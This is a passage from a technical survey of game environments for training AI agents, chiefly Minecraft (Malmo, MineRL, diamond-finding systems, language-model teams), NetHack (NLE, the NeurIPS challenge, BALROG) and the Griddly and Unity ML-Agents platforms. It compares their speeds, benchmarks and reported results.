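- In Mob Chase, agents in a pen earn 1 point each for cornering an animal together, or 0.2 for leaving through an exit.
- In Build Battle, two teams race to copy a structure. An agent gains 0.2 for each correct change to a block and loses 0.2 for each wrong one.
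- In Treasure Hunt, some members of a team fight monsters while another collects treasure and carries it out of a dungeon. If anyone dies, the whole team loses 1 point.

Mob Chase tests trust as well as skill. If an agent cannot catch the animal alone and gets no reward when its partner leaves, hunting has a higher expected reward than leaving only when there is at least a 20 percent chance that the partner joins in and the hunt succeeds.

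The organisers could change the weather, block types and size of the playing area, and kept the final settings secret. Agents played in round-robin leagues, and those with the highest total scores across all three games advanced. This made it risky to specialise in one game or one kind of opponent.

The competition drew 133 participants, according to Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge*. Many used standard reinforcement learning, but the winning team, from Bielefeld University, imitated recordings of people catching, attacking and defending. The team struggled most with changes in light, weather and the appearance of objects. The announcement gives no scores, so it is unclear how well any team cooperated. Katja Hofmann, who led the Malmo project, said that generalising across tasks and partners was "nowhere near solved".

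Malmo also had severe technical problems. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* reports that connections between agents and the game sometimes crashed, and that starting a run often took several attempts. Tasks from different Malmo contests may also need different versions of the software. Martin Balla's version of Malmo starts the clients automatically. It includes agents that trained on Mob Chase with parameter sharing for a little over 500,000 steps each, which is only seven hours of play at Minecraft's normal speed.

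### What MineRL added

Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in *MineRL*, addressed slow simulation by reducing how much of it agents need. They set up a public Minecraft server and recorded players who agreed to take part. They saved the messages between each player's client and the server, rather than video. These messages let them reconstruct everything the player saw and did, and re-render it with different lighting, textures or image sizes.

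The first MineRL release holds over 60 million pairs of observations and actions from 1,002 sessions. Guss and colleagues report more than 500 hours, but 60 million pairs at 20 per second make 833 hours, so the true length is probably well above 500. The recordings cover chopping trees, using a compass to find a place, obtaining particular items and free play. The data take up 130 gigabytes with low-resolution images.

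MineRL also gave Minecraft the standard Gym interface, so researchers could connect it to existing training software. Its version of Malmo is synchronous, which means the game waits for the agent's next action.

Guss and colleagues then compared agents with and without the recordings on the easiest tasks. In tree chopping, an agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns a reward of 1 for each log, up to 64. In navigation, it earns 100 for reaching the goal, and one version also rewards progress towards it.

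| Agent | Tree chopping | Navigation, reward only at the goal | Navigation, reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.8 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | 3.7 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| DQN pretrained on recordings | 4.2 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Copying recordings only | 43.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Typical human | 64 | 100 | 164 |

After about 12 million frames, the DQN chopped no more wood than an agent acting at random. Copying people worked far better, although its scores varied widely. Guss and colleagues conclude that methods using human data did better in every task, but pure copying did much worse than a DQN without any recordings when the agent received a reward for progress. Imitation helped most when useful rewards were hard to find by chance.

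### Twelve steps to a diamond

MineRL's hardest task is to find a diamond, starting with nothing. Minecraft enforces a strict order, because each material requires a tool made from earlier ones. The annual MineRL contests rewarded the first time an agent obtained each item:

| Item | What the agent needs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A tree | 1 |
| Planks | A log | 2 |
| Stick | Planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 |
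| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, crafting table | 8 |
| Cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestones, crafting table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks, crafting table | 32 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks, crafting table | 256 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

An agent therefore needs at least three logs, eleven cobblestones, three pieces of iron ore and some fuel before it can mine a diamond. It also has to find iron and diamonds underground without falling into lava, within the contest's limit of 15 minutes (18,000 steps).

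Random exploration can fail at the first item. Breaking a log by hand takes about three seconds, and progress is lost if the player lets go of the button. An agent that decided at random on each tick whether to hold the button would have to choose correctly 60 times in a row:

(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁸

The random agent in the tree-chopping test avoided most of this difficulty because it started with an axe. Later steps are also hard because doing them in the wrong order produces nothing. An agent that mines iron ore with a wooden pickaxe destroys the ore, gets no iron, and receives no signal that a stone pickaxe would have worked.

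If the only reward were for the diamond, discounting over as many as 18,000 steps would reduce it to almost nothing. The intermediate rewards shorten the gaps between rewards, but the agent also learns from them which items matter.

### Contests with a limit on experience

*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) invited teams to combine the recordings with reinforcement learning. The rules limited training to eight million steps, or 111 hours of play, and to four days on one machine with one graphics card. The organisers retrained the leading entries, so a team could not win by submitting a network trained on a large cluster.

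No team found a diamond in 2019. The winner averaged 61.6 points out of a possible 1,571. An agent with every item up to cobblestone would score 35, and one that also had a furnace and a stone pickaxe would score 99, so the winning agents were still mostly at the stone-tool stage.

In 2020, the organisers disguised the observations and actions as unlabelled lists of numbers to discourage teams from writing Minecraft knowledge into their programs. The best score fell to 39.6. Tencent's JueWu-MC won in 2021 with a score of 77.0.

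Other Minecraft contests, the BASALT competitions, had no numerical reward. *DIP-RL* (2023) explains that they described tasks only in words because some goals are easy for people to recognise but hard to express as a formula. The competitions encouraged researchers to train agents with human feedback as well as demonstrations.

### Three ways to reach diamonds

Systems without the contest's limits have since obtained diamonds. Each used a single agent, so none of these results concerns teamwork or competition.

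Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI wanted to use the huge supply of Minecraft videos online, which show what happened but not which keys the player pressed. Their method, described in *Video PreTraining*, had four steps:

1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while the researchers recorded their keys and mouse movements.
2. A network learned from these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it.
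3. It labelled about 70,000 hours of video, selected from the 270,000 hours that *MineDojo* lists. A second network then learned to predict the player's next action from earlier frames alone.
4. That network practised in the game, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The second step is easier than predicting what a player will do, because the later frames show the result. In the fourth step, a network without the video training earned almost no reward.

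DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) used no human recordings. It learned a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and trained its policy on sequences of events generated by that model. The setup still helped the agent, which received a reward for each of the 12 items, chose from a short list of actions that included crafting, and could break blocks faster than usual. The faster block breaking removed much of the button-holding problem.

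Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned only from recordings. It trained its world model on OpenAI's contractor data, practised inside that model and played the real game only when the researchers tested it.

| | Video pretraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
| Experience in the game | 16.8 billion steps | 100 million steps | None |
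| Hardware | 720 V100 cards for 9 days, then 80 cards for 6 days | One A100 card for about 9 days | 256 to 1,024 TPU v5p chips |
| Result | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute games | Every training run found diamonds | Diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute games |

DreamerV3 needed about 1/170 of the game experience that OpenAI's agent did, but the tasks were not equally hard. OpenAI's agent and Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard and had to drag items around the crafting menu. A diamond pickaxe also takes three diamonds. DreamerV3 does show that an agent can find a diamond without human recordings if researchers supply intermediate rewards and simpler controls. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn the whole chain without practising in Minecraft, although it rarely completes the chain.

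### Teams and societies of language models

Most multi-agent work in Minecraft since 2024 has used language models that researchers prompt rather than train. *CausalMACE* (2025), which presents one such team, traces the approach to single-agent systems such as Voyager and names AgentVerse (2023) as the first study of collaboration. The agents usually act by writing short programs with ready-made commands from Mineflayer, a library for controlling Minecraft characters. *MineStudio* (2024), which presents a package for training agents, argues that this oversimplifies the game. A command such as "collect 20 dirt" replaces hundreds of the decisions that agents in the diamond task had to learn.

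Yu and colleagues tested MineLand with Alex, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with vision. They measured how many times each agent had to write or revise its program before it obtained a set of tools.

| Condition | Wooden tools | Stone tools | Iron tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Two agents cooperating | 13 | 20 | 49 |
| Two agents competing | 6 | 10 | 27 |

Each agent in a cooperating pair needed about twice as many attempts as an agent working alone. Yu and colleagues report that cooperation reduced the work per agent by 20 percent, but that figure excludes the attempts spent on talking and dividing up the task. For a task this small, cooperation added far more attempts than it saved. Each figure comes from only three runs.

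MineLand's large capacity did not lead to large-scale cooperation. A hundred agents fought in one demonstration, but the scored tasks used far fewer. Human raters gave thirteen agents performing a scene from *Romeo and Juliet* the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, and gave a single agent cooking food a 5. In another test, two agents cooperated in more than eight of ten runs when their prompts described them as extraverted and agreeable, and in none when the prompts gave them no personality. Yu and colleagues compare this with human behaviour, but the agents may simply have followed a description that implied cooperation.

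*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, simulated much larger societies, with up to about 1,000 prompted agents. In a test with 500, the researchers assigned a few agents to spread a joke religion and counted how many others began to use its vocabulary. This is a reasonable measure of how widely the vocabulary spread, but it cannot show whether an agent's beliefs changed. The agents also did not learn their social habits in Minecraft, since their language model had already been trained on a great deal of text about towns, taxes and religions.

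Recent tests require more cooperation between agents. *PillagerBench* (2025) has teams of language-model agents compete against each other and reports that they improve through self-play by revising their tactics and their beliefs about the opponent, without changes to the model's weights. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) introduces tasks in which agents have to combine different abilities under time pressure.

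*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) returns to training, using reinforcement learning on language-model agents. In its Minecraft tasks, an agent may see a resource that only another agent can collect, so it has to take its partner's abilities into account. One version of the method learns to predict what the partner will do, and another learns to predict what remains to be done. The paper compares the method with two kinds of prompted team and with agents trained with a shared critic, which makes it one of the few direct tests in Minecraft of whether training improves teamwork.

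### Demonstrations or self-play?

Minecraft looks better suited to demonstrations than to self-play, partly because it runs slowly. Agents in Hide and Seek needed 31.7 billion environment steps to learn to defend against ramps. At MineRL's 58 steps per second, one copy of Minecraft would take 17 years to simulate that many steps, even with a single agent. But people have already recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of play.

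Finding a diamond involves no opponent, so self-play would not automatically produce an autocurriculum as it did in Hide and Seek. An agent that learns from human demonstrations gets examples of the whole sequence of steps in the right order.

But nobody has compared the two methods fairly on a multi-agent Minecraft task. The tree-chopping and diamond experiments compared demonstrations with trial and error by a single agent. MARLÖ's winner used demonstrations and competed against teams that used reinforcement learning, but a contest between whole systems cannot isolate the effect of one method. MineRL's recordings also mainly show people pursuing individual goals, so they contain few examples of dividing work or dealing with an opponent.

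A faster engine could make self-play practical. Craftium reaches about 12,000 steps per second with 16 worlds in parallel, enough for 31.7 billion single-agent steps in a month. Malagón and colleagues used one million steps of self-play to train two agents to fight in a closed cell. Craftium's limit of one agent per processor core rules out large populations but allows small teams like those in Hide and Seek. Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft, is faster still but replaces the three-dimensional world with a flat grid.

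### Open tools around a closed game

Malmo is under the MIT licence, as are the video-pretraining code, trained networks and contractor recordings that OpenAI released. Minecraft itself is a commercial product owned by Microsoft. Its licence lets users write modifications but not redistribute the game, and they cannot freely change the engine. Researchers who need to change the engine can use Craftium, which is fully open source, but the human recordings come from Minecraft and do not exactly match Craftium's worlds and controls.

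## NetHack: one agent in a very long game

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) presents an environment built around NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The environment has a single agent, so it cannot test cooperation or competition between learners. It is the limiting case in this comparison because all the complexity lies in one player's task. It also runs fast despite the game's very rich rules.

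### Hundreds of monsters and one life

The player's hero must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it and offer it to a god. Players call this *ascending*. The game has more than 450 items and 580 types of monster. Death is permanent, and each new hero starts at the top of a newly generated dungeon. People often take years to win for the first time, even with a detailed wiki.

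Much of the difficulty comes from how the rules combine. To reach Medusa, for example, the hero has to cross water, which rusts metal armour and wipes scrolls blank. A can of grease makes a bag waterproof, and greased armour stops a kraken from grabbing and drowning the hero. But a cursed can greases the hero's hands instead, and they drop their weapon. Medusa's gaze kills any hero who sees her, so the hero should cover their eyes with a towel or reflect the gaze back at her with a mirror.

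According to Küttler and colleagues, experts usually take tens of thousands of turns to win NetHack, and average winning games can last hundreds of thousands. They estimate that these games are 10 to 100 times as long as an episode in StarCraft or Dota 2.

### Symbols in, keystrokes out

NetHack draws its dungeon with letters and other text symbols. The environment passes this map to the agent as a grid of 21 × 79 numbers, each identifying one of 5,991 possible symbols. The agent also receives the hero's position, health, hunger and other statistics, the latest game message, and a list of up to 55 items the hero is carrying. The agent sees only part of the game state, because monsters can move and appear outside the hero's view.

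The 2020 version offers 93 actions, of which 16 are movements and 77 are commands such as eating, kicking, reading and praying. Each action is a keystroke, and its meaning depends on the situation. To throw a dagger, the agent presses *t*, then the letter of the dagger in its inventory, then a direction. The number of steps differs from the number of game turns, because an agent can waste many steps in menus while no game time passes, and a single "move far" command can cover many turns.

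### Why rich rules need not be slow

Küttler and colleagues ran seven environments with randomly acting agents for one minute each on the same laptop. Each environment has one agent, so the number of environment steps equals the number of agent steps.

| Environment | Content | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | A pole balanced on a cart | 76,880 |
| NetHack | Text-based dungeon game | 14,400 |
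| Procgen (CoinRun) | Generated two-dimensional platform game | 13,130 |
| Gym Retro (Airstriker) | Console shooting game | 1,310 |
| Arcade Learning Environment (*Montezuma's Revenge*) | Atari game | 900 |
| Obstacle Tower | Three-dimensional puzzle tower | 60 |
| MineRL | Minecraft | 60 |

At this speed, a billion steps of NetHack take 19 hours.

NetHack is fast because it is a compiled C program with a text display and no physics engine. It is also turn-based, so nothing happens between the hero's actions. It has hundreds of special rules, but the program runs most of them only when they apply. For example, it runs the rule about greased armour only when a kraken attacks. As with Go, the rules therefore barely raise W, the time for the world update, but they do raise the number of steps an agent needs to learn.

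The table supports the idea that a game's speed does not closely follow the complexity of its rules. *Montezuma's Revenge* has far simpler rules than NetHack but runs at a sixteenth of the speed, while CartPole has almost no rules and is only five times faster. The comparison does not isolate how much graphics slow a game down. Procgen draws images and runs nearly as fast as NetHack, and most of Minecraft's time per step does not depend on image size. The programming language also matters, as the rewrite of Neural MMO in C showed. Random agents rarely get far into the dungeon, so the figure of 14,400 mostly describes the early game.

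### The first learned agents

Küttler and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps each with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm designed for training on many processors. They used seven tasks and four kinds of hero, and limited the agents to moving, searching, kicking and eating. On the task of finding the stairs to the next level within 1,000 steps, success rates ranged from 50 percent for the tourist, a weak character, to 80 percent for the wizard. The agents learned to kick in locked doors, although a misplaced kick can injure or kill the hero.

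When the reward was the game's score, the monk averaged 748 points and reached dungeon level 5.4, while the tourist averaged 11 points. The hardest task was to find a character called the Oracle, which happened in only one game, by luck.

Küttler and colleagues also tried giving agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It raised the valkyrie's success at finding stairs by 16 percentage points but lowered the wizard's by 13, and it worsened results in a task that rewarded eating. They doubt that such bonuses can take an agent far in NetHack, because nearly everything it meets is new. Agents needed at least 1,000 training dungeons before they did almost as well in dungeons they hadn't seen as in the ones they had trained on, whereas 32 maps were enough in Neural MMO.

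### Hand-written programs against networks

The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge invited programmers and machine-learning researchers to compete at the same game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 registrations and 631 submissions. Agents could use all 113 keyboard actions and had to play every kind of hero. The organisers ranked them by number of games won and then by median score, with 4,096 games per submission in the final phase.

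No agent came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network category. The best single game by a hand-written program scored five times as many points as the best by a neural-network entry. A player needs at least 12,200 points to win the game, and people who win average 6.98 million.

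These figures probably understate the advantage of hand-written programs over learning, because the best "neural" entry, RAPH, was mostly hand-written. Its programmers coded the rules for exploring, eating and managing items, and used a trained network only for fighting. The strongest fully learned entry came from Kakao Brain, which trained each policy for 10 billion steps on 224 processor cores and 16 V100 graphics cards. At the team's stated speed of 100,000 frames per second, that takes about 28 hours. Each core handled about 450 frames per second, a small fraction of what a laptop can simulate, which suggests that running the networks took far more time than simulating the game.

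AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. Exploration stops when a monster appears, and fighting stops when the hero needs urgent healing. In a fight, the program scores 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and takes the highest-scoring one. To avoid starvation, the hero eats fresh corpses until full, falls back on stored rations, and prays if about to faint.

Hambro and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Programmers can write a strategy directly, while a learning agent has to discover it one keystroke at a time from rare rewards. Programmers can also include facts from the wiki, such as monsters' strengths, but it is unclear how best to give such knowledge to a network. A program can easily store a fact and use it thousands of turns later, whereas learning connections over such long periods is still an open problem. These explanations are plausible,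 but the challenge compared whole systems and did not test them separately.

The scoring also distorted how agents played. Because the median depends on weak heroes as well as strong ones, some teams kept their heroes on the first level, away from dangerous monsters. Those heroes scored a few safe points and often starved. Other teams saved time by ending a game once the score was high enough. AutoAscend could score much higher with a strong hero, and one in 20 of its valkyries scored more than 30,000 points.

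### Learning from recorded games

By 2020, one public server had stored more than five million NetHack games. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) presents a large dataset for training agents on recorded play. According to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), one part of it contains human games without the players' keystrokes, like the online Minecraft videos that OpenAI had to label. The other part contains AutoAscend's games with the keystrokes. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* adds a dataset that also labels each step with the higher-level behaviour it belongs to, so that a network can learn strategies as well as keystrokes.

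AutoAscend's games are easier to copy, but they come from a program that never got close to winning. *Katakomba* (2023), a set of tools for learning from recorded play, sorts the games by type of hero. For the 13 basic types, the median game lasts 18,000 to 42,000 turns but ends no deeper than dungeon level 4. An agent that copied these games perfectly would still spend most of its time near the top of the dungeon.

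*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hand-written program was still the best NetHack player in late 2024, and that even networks trained on billions of examples from recorded games had made very limited progress.

### Language models in the dungeon

BALROG tests language models on NetHack and five easier games without first training them on these games. In NetHack, the model receives a written description of its surroundings, a map in text symbols, the hero's statistics and inventory, and its last 16 observations. It replies with the name of its next action. If the reply is invalid, the game carries out a default action. In a second version, the model also receives an image of the map.

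Paglieri and colleagues used recorded human games to estimate how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. An agent gets the higher of the percentages for its dungeon level and its experience level. They did not use the game's own score because players can win with very different numbers of points. A result of 2 percent means that about 2 percent of people who got that far won, and is a poor guide to how much of the game the agent completed. The measure may overrate an agent that rushes downwards, since a human at the same depth would usually have a stronger character.

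In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average score of the 13 models, at 1.57 percent over five games. Seven models scored zero. GPT-4o often died after eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when the researchers asked about it.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, list several of the best results:

| Agent | Progress | What the figure describes |
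|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | 1.57% | Average of 5 games |
| GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox, a set of NetHack tools | 12.56% | Best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra on BALROG's leaderboard | 20.61% | Best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG | 25.66% | Best of 10 first games |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG | 40.8% | Best game in 10 series of 5 |

The first row, from the original BALROG study, is an average and the others are best games, so the improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. None of these agents won, which would have counted as 100 percent.

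PRO-LONG gives a coding agent a complete log of everything it has observed and done, which it can search by writing programs. The log carried over between games in each series of five. The best score per series averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it. This is good evidence that a searchable record helps an agent learn from its deaths, but the agent may have remembered parts of the dungeon, because every game in a series used the same random seed. Küttler and colleagues require tests in unfamiliar dungeons, where such memories would not help.

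### When the policy costs more than the game

When a language model chooses the actions, the speed of NetHack hardly matters. If the model takes one second to choose an action, the laptop simulates the result in less than a ten-thousandth of that time. Minecraft is slower, at 60 steps per second, but would still account for less than 2 percent of the total time. The time for one policy call, p in the runtime formula, is therefore larger than everything else, and the easiest way to save computation is to make fewer or shorter calls.

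*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can save by giving 14 language models NetHack's basic commands, a library of 78 ready-made skills such as "explore" and "fight_melee", or both. Each skill is a short program that can carry out many commands and returns control when it finishes or something unexpected happens.

| Average per game | Basic commands | Both | Skills |
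|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on BALROG's measure | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Text processed (million tokens) | 6.72 | 3.54 | 1.74 |
| Estimated cost | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

At this average price, the 4,096 games of a final submission to the NetHack Challenge would cost about $17,800 with basic commands. With skills, they would cost about $2,400. These costs help explain why BALROG tests each model on only a few games, even though luck strongly affects the result of each one.

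The skills also improved learning. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates in each condition. With skills, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large as with basic commands. This supports the first explanation for AutoAscend's success, that an agent with ready-made strategies doesn't have to discover them one keystroke at a time. However, a skill can cover many game steps, so the agents with skills also experienced more of the game per update.

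### Open code and an older version of the game

The NetHack General Public License, an open-source licence, covers both the game and the learning environment. Anyone may use and change the code, but must release modified versions under the same terms. This is stricter than the MIT licence, but it gives researchers access to the whole game, unlike the licences of StarCraft II and Minecraft. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) uses this access to let researchers build small tasks from NetHack's monsters, items and rules, such as finding a wand and using it in a fight.

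Küttler and colleagues built the environment on NetHack 3.6.6, released in 2020. LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026) reports more than 3,100 fixes and changes in the latest version. As players move to it, new recordings of human games will match the 2020 environment less closely.

### Several heroes in one dungeon

The licence would let researchers add more heroes, but the game's design makes this difficult. NetHack waits for its only player to act, so an agent that opened a menu would hold up everyone else. The program would need rules for the order of actions, and a separate inventory, field of view and remembered map for each hero. NetHack also simulates only the level the hero is on. If a team split up, the program would have to run several levels at once, and W would grow with the number of occupied levels. A hero who died early would miss most of the game, which would leave little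 experience of teamwork to learn from.

The existing game has weaker substitutes for playing alongside other agents. Heroes start with a pet, which the game controls but which responds to how the hero treats it. One of the original tasks rewards reaching the stairs with the pet alongside. NetHack can also leave a dead hero's ghost and belongings for a later hero to find. Küttler and colleagues switched this feature off because it made results less consistent. With it on, agents could affect one another without playing in the same game at the same time.

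All of these NetHack experiments used one hero at a time. Paglieri and colleagues suggest adding teamwork to BALROG through the cooking game *Overcooked* and the card game Hanabi. ALEM is closer to a multiplayer NetHack. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) had language models cooperate in ALEM across nine generated levels.

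## Griddly and Unity ML-Agents: tools for building an environment

Griddly and Unity ML-Agents are platforms that let researchers design their own games and choose how many agents each game has. The same software can run a puzzle for one agent or a fight between dozens. NetHack, by contrast, was designed for one hero, and adding a second would mean rewriting much of the game.

Each engine still limits what people can build. Griddly can only simulate grid worlds. Unity can simulate almost anything, but each additional agent adds to the time needed to simulate physics, render images and pass messages. Neither platform has a fixed agent count or level of complexity, and the speed of each depends on the environment people build with it.

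### A game in a text file

Even a simple grid game needs a map, moving objects, rewards and a way to draw the board. *Griddly* (Bamford, Huang and Lucas, 2021) provides all of these in a fast C++ engine, so researchers don't have to program them again for every game.

Researchers describe the game in a text file written in YAML, a common format for configuration files. The file has three main parts. The first sets the players, the levels and the conditions for winning or losing. The second lists the objects, each with a letter that represents it in level maps, a picture and any variables it needs, such as health points. The third defines the actions and what they do to each kind of object.

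One of the example games is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into holes. Each rule names the object that acts and the object in the square it is heading for. The rules in the documentation for Griddly amount to this:

| Object that acts | Target square | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Empty or a hole | The player moves there |
| Box | Empty | The box moves there |
| Player | A box | The player moves there, and the box has to make the same move |
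| Box | A hole | The box disappears |

The third rule uses a command called *cascade*, which the Griddly tutorial introduces for pushing boxes. It passes the player's move on to the box. Suppose a level has a single row with walls (w), the player (A), a box (b), an empty square and a hole (h):

w A b . h w

When the player moves right, the third rule applies, and the engine checks whether the box can move right too. The next square is empty, so the second rule moves the box and the player follows:

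w . A b h w

Another move to the right pushes the box into the hole. No boxes remain, so the player wins. The player can't push two boxes at once because no rule lets a box move into another box, so the file doesn't need a separate rule against it.

### Observations and players

Griddly offers four types of observation. The symbolic type, *vector*, uses numbers to show which kinds of object are in each square. The other three are images: *block* draws simple shapes, *sprite* draws flat pictures, and *isometric* shows the board at an angle, as many strategy games do. A game can use several types at once, so agents can train on vector observations while a person watches the images. Researchers can also limit each agent's view to a small window that moves and turns with it.

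Griddly has three player modes. In single-player games, one player usually controls one object. In multi-player games, each player has its own observations and controls only certain objects. In the real-time strategy mode, a player commands many units and must specify which one acts. A player with 50 units is still a single agent, as AlphaStar is when it commands an army in StarCraft II.

According to Griddly's package page, users can copy the state of a game at any point. This is useful for tree search, the method behind the best Pommerman programs.

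Bamford and colleagues trained agents on five levels of each of ten single-player games, using vector, block and sprite observations. No observation type was consistently best. In one version of Sokoban, only agents given block images earned the maximum reward, and they did so on three of the five levels. However, each combination of level and observation type had only one run of 1.28 million steps, so luck may explain the difference.

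In a maze game, the size of the agents' view seemed to matter. Agents that observed the whole maze never found the exit, while those with a small window found it in 3 of 15 runs, sometimes by following the walls. In a separate test on six games, agents trained for ten million steps on three levels of a game and then tried two new levels. They solved only one of the 12 test levels.

### What images cost on the same engine

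Bamford and colleagues also measured Griddly's speed with symbols and with images. They compared it with DeepMind Lab2D, another grid-world platform, on a box-pushing game with three board sizes. The figures are in frames per second, and each frame is one environment step.

| Board | Griddly, symbols | Griddly, images | Lab2D, symbols | Lab2D, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 72,790 | 5,023 | 20,562 | 12,815 |
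| 50 × 50 | 65,056 | 3,769 | 17,036 | 984 |
| 100 × 100 | 60,232 | 1,936 | 8,577 | 318 |

Both platforms ran on the same hardware, which the paper does not name. A randomly acting agent played a million frames in each test.

On the smallest board, a Griddly step took 0.014 milliseconds with symbolic observations and 0.199 milliseconds with images. The rules, board and engine were the same, so the images must account for the extra 0.185 milliseconds, which is 93 percent of the step time with images. This comparison isolates o, the time to build an observation, better than a comparison between different games, such as NetHack and Minecraft. On the largest board, images made Griddly 31 times slower.

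Lab2D drew the smallest board two and a half times as fast as Griddly but was much slower on the larger ones. Griddly draws its images on a graphics processor, which probably adds a fixed delay to each image and saves time only when there is a lot to draw.

Griddly was far faster than MiniGrid, a popular set of grid puzzles written in Python. In a similar game, it ran 50 times as fast with symbolic observations and 40 times as fast with images, but it used 106 megabytes of memory instead of 49. The difference in speed shows how slow a Python environment can be, as did the rewrite of Neural MMO in C.

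These tests did not include the time to run a neural network or measure how speed changes with the number of agents. Each agent needs its own observation, so if 100 agents each received an image of the smallest board, and every image took as long as in the test, Griddly would run only about 50 environment steps per second. Smaller views would help, but a large population in Griddly would almost certainly have to learn from symbols instead of images.

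### The limits of a description language

A Griddly file can only combine commands the engine already has, while a programming language lets the designer write any rule. Each Griddly rule also involves one acting object and one target. In Level-Based Foraging, whether agents can collect an item depends on the combined levels of all the agents loading it at that moment. This rule takes a few lines of Python but would need a workaround in Griddly.

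Bamford and colleagues reply that simple commands can be combined into many kinds of game. Objects and players can have their own variables, which is enough to create resource systems, and there are commands for random movement and ranged attacks. They also argue that leaving out physical detail lets researchers concentrate on higher-level problems. For example, an agent can learn where to push a box without dealing with friction.

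The restricted format also has practical advantages. A text editor can check the file for mistakes as the designer types, a program in any language can generate new levels or rules, and designers get the speed of C++ without writing any. The format seems worth its restrictions for games close to the ones Griddly's creators had in mind. Researchers building other kinds of games would have to add commands to the engine, which is possible because Griddly is open source, but they would lose much of the saving in work.

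### Unity's engine and the Python trainer

Unity is a commercial engine for making video games, with realistic lighting and physics. ML-Agents is an open-source toolkit that connects it to reinforcement-learning software. The simulated world and the learning algorithm run as two separate programs. According to Juliani and colleagues, a training step works roughly like this:

1. Sensors collect each agent's observations. These can be lists of numbers, camera images or the distances to objects along a set of rays.
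2. Unity sends the observations to a Python program.
3. The Python program runs the policies and sends back the actions.
4. The designer's C# code carries out each action, for instance by applying a force to the agent's body.
5. The engine updates the physics, and another piece of C# code sets the rewards.

Every policy has a *behaviour name*, and designers can make several agents share parameters by giving them the same name. In an example football game, the two strikers share one name and the goalkeeper has another. Designers can also let a person or a script control an agent. After training, the network can run inside the game without Python.

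The C# code can change the world while agents train. It can add obstacles once the agents reach a certain skill level, or vary gravity so that they don't rely on one setting. Unlike the rules in a Griddly file, this code isn't limited to a fixed list of commands.

### Twelve agents that never meet

Juliani and colleagues measured the average time per step over 1,000 steps in four example environments. Dividing the number of agents by this time gives the throughput.

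| Environment | Agents | Observation per agent | Time per step | Agent-steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 number | 0.803 ms | 1,245 |
| 3D Ball | 12 | 8 numbers | 5.05 ms | 2,376 |
| GridWorld | 1 | 84 × 84 image | 2.04 ms | 490 |
| Visual Food Collector | 4 | 84 × 84 image | 9.23 ms | 433 |

The paper does not name the computer used for these tests. At these speeds, one copy of 3D Ball would need about five days to produce a billion agent-steps, and one copy of Visual Food Collector about 27 days. Griddly's smallest board would take less than four hours with symbols.

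The 12 agents in 3D Ball do not interact. Each one tilts its own platform to keep a ball from falling off. Unity's *Getting Started with Balance Ball* describes each platform as an independent agent and explains that there are 12 to speed up training. 3D Ball is therefore 12 copies of a single-agent task, with an agent count of one. The 2,376 agent-steps per second measure how fast Unity can run parallel copies, not how well it handles interaction between agents.

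In Visual Food Collector, four agents compete for the same food. Each agent-step took 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 2.0 in GridWorld, which has only one agent. Sharing a world seems to have saved little time per agent, probably because each agent needs its own image. But the scenes differ, and no game appears in the table both with and without images, so these results are weaker evidence than Griddly's of how much images slow a simulation.

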